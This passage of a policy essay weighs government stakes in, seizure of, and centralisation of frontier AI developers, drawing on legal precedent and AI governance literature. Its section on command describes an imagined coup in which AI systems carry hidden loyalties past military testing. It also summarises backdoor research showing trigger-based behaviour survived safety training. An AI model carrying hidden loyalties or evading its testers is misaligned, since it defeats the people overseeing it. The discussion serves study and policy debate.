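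The main precedent is Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take just under 10 percent of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel was losing money and needed the cash, much as Anglo-Persian had in 1914.

Anthropic is in a very different position. It went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that its first day of trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that price the two proposals would cost:

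- **5 percent:** 0.05 × $1.75 trillion = $87.5 billion, almost ten times what the government put into Intel.
- **50 percent:** 0.5 × $1.75 trillion = $875 billion, roughly the American defence budget for 2025.

Buyers of large stakes usually pay more than the market price. A premium of 20 percent would raise the figures for one company to $105 billion and $1.05 trillion.

There may also not be enough shares for sale. Anthropic sold 980 million at $83 each in its base offering, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day, to about $97. At that price, a value of $1.75 trillion implies about 18 billion shares in total. A 5 percent stake is about 900 million shares, nearly as many as the company sold to the public. To get half the company, the government would have to buy out founders, employees and early investors.

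A government that owned half of Anthropic's ordinary shares could collect half of any dividends, but it could not choose most of the directors or outvote the founders. According to the company's filing, a trust elects a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. If the other 49.9 percent is spread evenly across the ordinary shares, the government would have about a quarter of the total vote on those matters.

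Companies could instead issue new shares and give them to the government, which seems closer to Altman's idea. To hand over 5 percent, Anthropic would create one new share for every 19 that exist. Handing over 50 percent would require doubling the number of shares, which would halve everyone else's portion. Existing shareholders would bear the whole cost because the Treasury would pay nothing.

Special rights can give a government control of a company for much less money than ordinary shares. In June 2025 the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel in return for a "golden share", which gives the government a veto over decisions such as moving production abroad. The government paid nothing for the share, which it could demand because the president can block foreign takeovers on security grounds. An American AI company that no foreigner is trying to buy doesn't need that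 approval, although it might accept similar terms to avoid another export order.

### Seizing a company

A government that wants full control can take over the company itself. In the United States, a president who tries this without authorization from Congress is likely to lose in court.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman thought a shutdown would endanger American troops. The existing managers stayed but worked under government orders. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (the Steel Seizure case). The Court found that no statute authorised the seizure, and that Congress had considered and rejected such a power when it wrote a law on strikes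 in 1947. It also held that Truman's position as commander-in-chief did not entitle him to seize private property at home to keep production going.

Judges still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. This helps explain why Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation even though they fitted the case badly. A president who seized an AI developer would also look for a statute. An old section of the military draft law lets the president take over a plant, in return for fair payment, if it refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. But Congress wrote it for producers of "articles or materials", and it isn't clear that a judge would apply it to software.

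Truman returned the steel mills as soon as the Supreme Court ruled against him, and the owners had lost little. A court could not undo the seizure of an AI company so easily. Officials could copy a model's weights within hours, and an order to return them would not guarantee that every copy had been deleted.

Congress could authorise a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at market value. The rule applies in emergencies too. After the government seized coal mines in the Second World War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ordered it in 1951 to compensate one owner for losses it had caused. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, so model weights probably do as well. Anthropic alone would have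 cost about $1.75 trillion at its first-day value. A law that made companies give up half their shares for nothing would also face a Fifth Amendment objection, unless Congress could persuade judges that it was a tax.

Restricting a technology costs the government far less than taking ownership of it, because courts rarely award compensation for a rule that leaves the owner with a valuable business. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best public model in June and had no obvious way to recover the money. The lower cost gives officials a strong reason to prefer licences and export letters to ownership, even when they want a similar result.

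Some countries can move faster than the United States. On a Saturday in April 2025, the British Parliament passed a law that let ministers direct operations at British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close its blast furnaces. The government took control that weekend without buying the company. But a government can seize only what is within its jurisdiction. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that gave it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

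### China's means of control

The Chinese government has most of the same powers, and companies have much less chance of resisting them in court. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. American law requires no such review, although much of the Chinese assessment concerns political content rather than hacking or weapons. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Large private companies also have Communist Party committees.

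China also shows that a state can gain influence over a company by owning very little of it. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and with it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. That gave it more influence over the board than $875 billion of ordinary shares would buy at Anthropic. When the United States tried to force a sale of TikTok in 2020, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, so ByteDance also needed Beijing's permission to sell.

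Such wide discretion has drawbacks. A regulatory campaign against Chinese technology companies that began in late 2020 cut their market value by more than $1 trillion and frightened investors. The government later tried to reassure them, but it had no independent courts to make its promises believable.

China has also let companies such as Moonshot publish the weights of their leading models, which leaves others free to take the technology. The state still controls what these companies do at home, but it can't stop a foreign army from running a model it has already downloaded.

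American practice became somewhat more like China's in 2026, with secret tests and informal approvals. But Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won much of its case in California, and continued selling to the government.

### Countries without a leading developer

Government control of a technology affects foreign users differently from domestic ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the June order demonstrated a risk that had been theoretical. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable without warning and had no contractual remedy. A private supplier normally wants to keep its foreign customers, but that commercial interest protects them less as its home government makes more of the decisions.

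Most countries cannot build a rival model. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the cost of training frontier models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of cheaper measures. Governments could negotiate guaranteed access, pool resources with their neighbours, train specialists and fix basic security failings, which still cause most successful intrusions. They could also run models, including open-weight ones, on computers they control.

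Open models give real protection, but they lag behind the best closed models. In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the break-in once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A country that relied on Kimi K3 for cyber defence would have a useful tool that nobody could switch off, but an attacker might have a better one. The country would also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights.

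Washington could break a promise of access, as states can break any agreement, but a few countries could retaliate. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC. An American president would have to think harder about cutting them off than about cutting off a country with nothing to withhold.

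Foreign users may be more vulnerable to a future order. The June order hurt Americans as much as anyone because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users, and that gave the government a reason to end it quickly. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since updated its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, a future order could cut off only them, and the government might have less reason to end it quickly because they don't vote in American elections.

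## Whether a single government project would be safer than competing firms

In 2026 the American government dealt with AI companies one at a time, through contracts, letters and requests. Some people think it should instead combine the leading companies' work in a single project under its direction. They expect this to keep out spies, end a dangerous race between American firms and give the technology a proper chain of command. Opponents expect it to concentrate power, slow research and alarm China. Most of the evidence is indirect, because no country has merged its leading AI developers.

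### Three versions of the proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expected companies to merge their efforts more or less "voluntarily" in a joint venture with the government, rather than be literally nationalised. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

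Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report. Despite its name, the programme would leave the companies in private hands. The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for their supplies. Neither measure would by itself protect a model from theft or make it safer, so the plan is mainly meant to speed up AGI development.

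In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues from the left that control of AI is "a sovereignty question" and that the government should take over the AI companies without compensating their owners. He objects to a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage. Such a high threshold is a good reason not to let a company write its own rules, but it supports stricter rules as much as it supports confiscation. Ackerman also worries that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but a president who seized the companies under the Defense Production Act, as he proposes, would probably embed it further.

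Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by late May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts were doing well, but the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so he may still be right.

### Protecting models from theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the finished product without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner thinks that a private company probably can't withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and that this alone almost justifies a state project. The government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly and guard the data centres. It would also have one organisation to protect instead of several.

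AI companies' security has been weak. The research organisation RAND grades it on five levels, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that no AI company had reached even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Harris and Harris (2025) concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that China had almost certainly penetrated the American labs.

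Governments lose secrets too, as Klaus Fuchs's spying at Los Alamos showed. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools, and North Korean hackers used one of them the next year in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

Suppose that three firms have equally good models, and that spies have a 10 percent chance each year of stealing each firm's model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one firm loses its model is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Merging the firms into a single project with the same defences would cut the risk to 10 percent. If government help cut the risk for each organisation to 3 percent, the total risk would be about 9 percent with three firms and 3 percent with a single project. Government help alone would therefore achieve most of the reduction from 27 to 3 percent, without a merger.

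The numbers also depend on spies trying no harder against a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that a single project would attract earlier and more serious attacks. China could assign more people to stealing from a more valuable target, while a terrorist group mostly couldn't. A merger is therefore more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from China. A very large project might also employ more people and use more buildings than the separate firms did, which would give spies more ways in.

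The security case for centralising therefore depends on whether the government can protect several companies nearly as well as one. Forethought thinks it can, though the authors say they aren't security experts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how government hackers could test the labs' defences, agencies could share intelligence about attackers, and officials could buy only from companies whose security has been verified. In 2026 a RAND task force of company, government and academic experts was still defining the requirements for the highest security level, so neither a state project nor a private firm had a finished standard to adopt.

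### Racing at home and abroad

A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so competition favours careless developers. A single American project would have no domestic rivals, although teams inside it might still compete.

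Companies could also agree to slow down together. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that companies fear antitrust investigations if they cooperate. Congress could create a narrow antitrust exemption for joint safety work, which would be much easier than merging the companies.

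Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up once AI systems do most AI research. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and officials must decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run. A regulator that takes months to write a rule would be useless then. But if progress stays slow enough for inspectors to follow, rules that apply to every firm can remove much of the advantage of cutting corners without ending competition.

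Competition can also improve safety. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in one another's models, and customers may pay for reliability if they can recognise it. The researchers who found the way around Fable's safeguards, for example, worked for Amazon, not Anthropic. A single project would have fewer such critics, and it might keep their findings secret. The nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent. In December 1949 the government's plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in a military experiment, and people living downwind didn't learn of it until 1986.

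Ending the domestic race could also intensify the one with China. Supporters hope a merged project would get far enough ahead to pause for safety work. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps faster. In an interview with Lawfare, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that neither country can assume it will have a substantial lead.

Even a large lead doesn't guarantee a pause. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious programme, only one of them, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, left for reasons of conscience. Politicians who had spent heavily on beating China to AGI might find it just as hard to stop when they were close to building it.

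### Whether one project would be faster

Pooling the companies' chips would let a single project train larger models. Belfield's paper suggests that the computing power behind the largest training run could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, released in 2023, and 2030, or about 3.7-fold a year. If three equal companies merged, the project would have three times the computing power of any one of them, equal to about ten months of growth at that rate. The gain would come only once, so a year of disruption from the merger would outweigh it. A project could free more chips by serving fewer customers, but those it stopped serving would be worse off.

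Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that markets are a way of discovering which ideas work. If the government owned AI systems, officials would decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. The Soviet Union did something similar in the late 1960s, when it decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers and cut back several of its own designs. The copies could run much existing software, but they committed Soviet industry to following IBM.

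The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years, but its leaders knew what they were trying to build and could pursue several methods at once with almost unlimited money. A state project would probably do well if AGI mainly requires more chips and electricity, and much worse if it requires an idea that most experts currently think is wrong.

Thierer weakens his case by treating a full takeover and a small government shareholding as versions of the same danger. The government's stake in Intel came without a board seat, so it gives officials little power to direct the company's research. His argument applies much better to a merged project, where researchers with an unpopular idea couldn't take it to a competitor.

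People also disagree about whether speed is desirable. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission would count a slower programme as a failure. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might welcome bureaucratic delays, provided China slowed down too.

### Who would command the project

Aschenbrenner likens private control of superintelligence to giving Elon Musk the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, legislatures and generals who refuse illegal orders have checked governments' military power for centuries. Companies have nothing comparable, he says, and their special governance structures failed their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

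In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) accept that a company's chief executive could become dangerously powerful, but doubt that the government's traditional checks would survive. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems replaced them, a leader could have a workforce that always obeys.

They illustrate the danger with an imaginary state project. Its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then tells those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. The armed forces test the models and find nothing, because the project has more AI expertise than anyone outside it. They then put the models into drones and tanks, which the director eventually uses to take over the government.

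Nobody has attempted such a coup, but parts of the story have some experimental support. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The experiment shows that hidden behaviour is possible, but because those models were much simpler than the ones in the story, it doesn't show that such behaviour would escape a determined search.

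A single project makes each step easier. If several developers had similar ability, one company's experts could examine another's models, and the armed forces could buy systems that monitor one another. Companies that compete for customers also have a reason to sell their best models, which gives other people similar tools, while a monopoly could keep its best models to itself.

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI in 2025, has expressed a similar fear, saying that he worries less about *The Terminator* than about *1984*, meaning a government that uses AI to watch people and control what they learn. An elected government could do this without a coup, using the powers it already has.

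Merging the companies could even weaken the government's control. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out that a government with only one capable AI supplier has no leverage over it. The managers of a joint venture might therefore become harder to overrule than any company's executives.

The argument for competition assumes that it will last. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that, once AI fully automates AI research, there is a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in four months. A company that reached this point four months before its rivals could leave them far behind. The choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one, and Aschenbrenner's case would look much better. Forethought suggests preventing this by making the leading company sell its rivals the weights of somewhat older models, trained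 with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

Forethought concludes that centralising is probably harmful because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote that analysis, so it is not independent of the report on coups. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher, and expects a single project to be more careful, could accept most of their reasoning and still favour centralisation.

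Good rules could make a state project less dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project should exist, but proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to forbid the training of new models. Staff could trigger an emergency pause and raise objections through a protected channel, which would have to resolve the objections as well as record them. Urgent warnings would go directly to top leaders, as in a system that American intelligence agencies set up around 1959. That system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour in its first year.

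Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks placed on it. A government can cancel its own rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. But competition also depends on law, since a president who controls the antitrust authorities and export licences could help one firm defeat the rest.

### How rivals might react

Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that other countries would try to stop an American bid for AI dominance. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the argument, one country could dominate the rest if the bid succeeded, and everyone might suffer if its builders lost control of the AI. Rivals would therefore threaten sabotage, and the threat might deter the project. *Superintelligence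 Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories. It notes that deterrence through sabotage would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt the other's work. A merged project might meet neither condition, because the secrecy and security that protect it from thieves would also protect it from saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on threatening missile attacks, which would be far more dangerous.

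However, China might not care much who owns an American superintelligence. If its leaders believed that a private company was close to building one, they would expect the US government to use it or take it over. A state project would remove any doubt and give them one obvious target. The danger would be greatest if the government announced the project as a race for dominance, roughly as the commission described it in 2024.

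Centralisation has a diplomatic advantage because a government that runs the only advanced project in its country can promise to stop it, and foreign inspectors would have fewer places to check. This advantage would be modest where regulation was already strong, since a government with the legal power to stop licensed companies' training runs could make a similar promise about them.

### Designs between the two extremes

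A government doesn't have to choose between one project and an unregulated market.

| Design | Harms it reduces | Harms it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed firms under security rules | Theft and careless releases | Pressure to move fast, and powerful chief executives |
| Public-private consortium of allies | Racing between allies, and command by one government | China's reaction, and leaks through more members |
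| One training project with several private sellers | Domestic racing to train models, and loss of public access | The power of whoever gets the best models first |
| Several projects under one regulator | Corner-cutting, and dependence on one developer | Theft from the weakest project, and abuse of the regulator's power |

**Licensing** is the easiest option to start because it needs no merger. Belfield proposes that companies meet stricter security standards as their models become more capable, and that only those that comply be allowed to accumulate the chips for the largest training runs. Independent testers would examine each model before release. But a company could still rush through training to beat its rivals, and much of the danger may arise before release, when only its own staff can use the model.

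**An allied consortium** would move the largest training runs to heavily guarded shared facilities. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot project, investing more if it works, then bringing in the remaining projects and finally seeking agreements with adversaries. The United States already has some of the institutions, since the Genesis Mission involves 17 national laboratories, according to *White House Orders AI for Science*. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and includes a draft treaty, although the author presents it as unfinished work.

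If allies joined the project, they would have a say in how it used its models, which would be a check on an American president. That check might not last. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against others without each other's consent, but Congress cut Britain off from nuclear information in 1946. Adding members would also give more people access to secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos as part of the British team.

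**One training project with several sellers** would limit the state's monopoly to the most dangerous stage. Forethought suggests a central body that only trains and safety-tests the underlying models. It would have to share versions nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would preserve a good deal of public access, but all the companies would depend on one source, and a hidden loyalty in the original model might survive in everything they sold.

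**Several projects under one regulator** would each need permission before training a significantly more capable model. This does more to prevent a race than licensing releases does, because a company gains little by skipping safety work if the regulator won't let it train the next model. Davidson and colleagues also want the armed forces to buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single developer could compromise them all.

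The regulator would need to be independent of the people who want faster progress. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent oversight bodies with the power to demand evidence, alongside competing public, private and open-source AI. Open models would complicate this design because nobody can recall them once they are released.

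Supervised competition is also easier to reverse. A government can still merge several licensed companies if they prove impossible to secure, but it may struggle to break up a single project once the project's managers control the best models. Aschenbrenner would reply that a late merger would be chaotic and that spies might already have taken the weights. Those risks are a good reason to improve the companies' security immediately and prepare an emergency plan, but both are possible without merging the companies.
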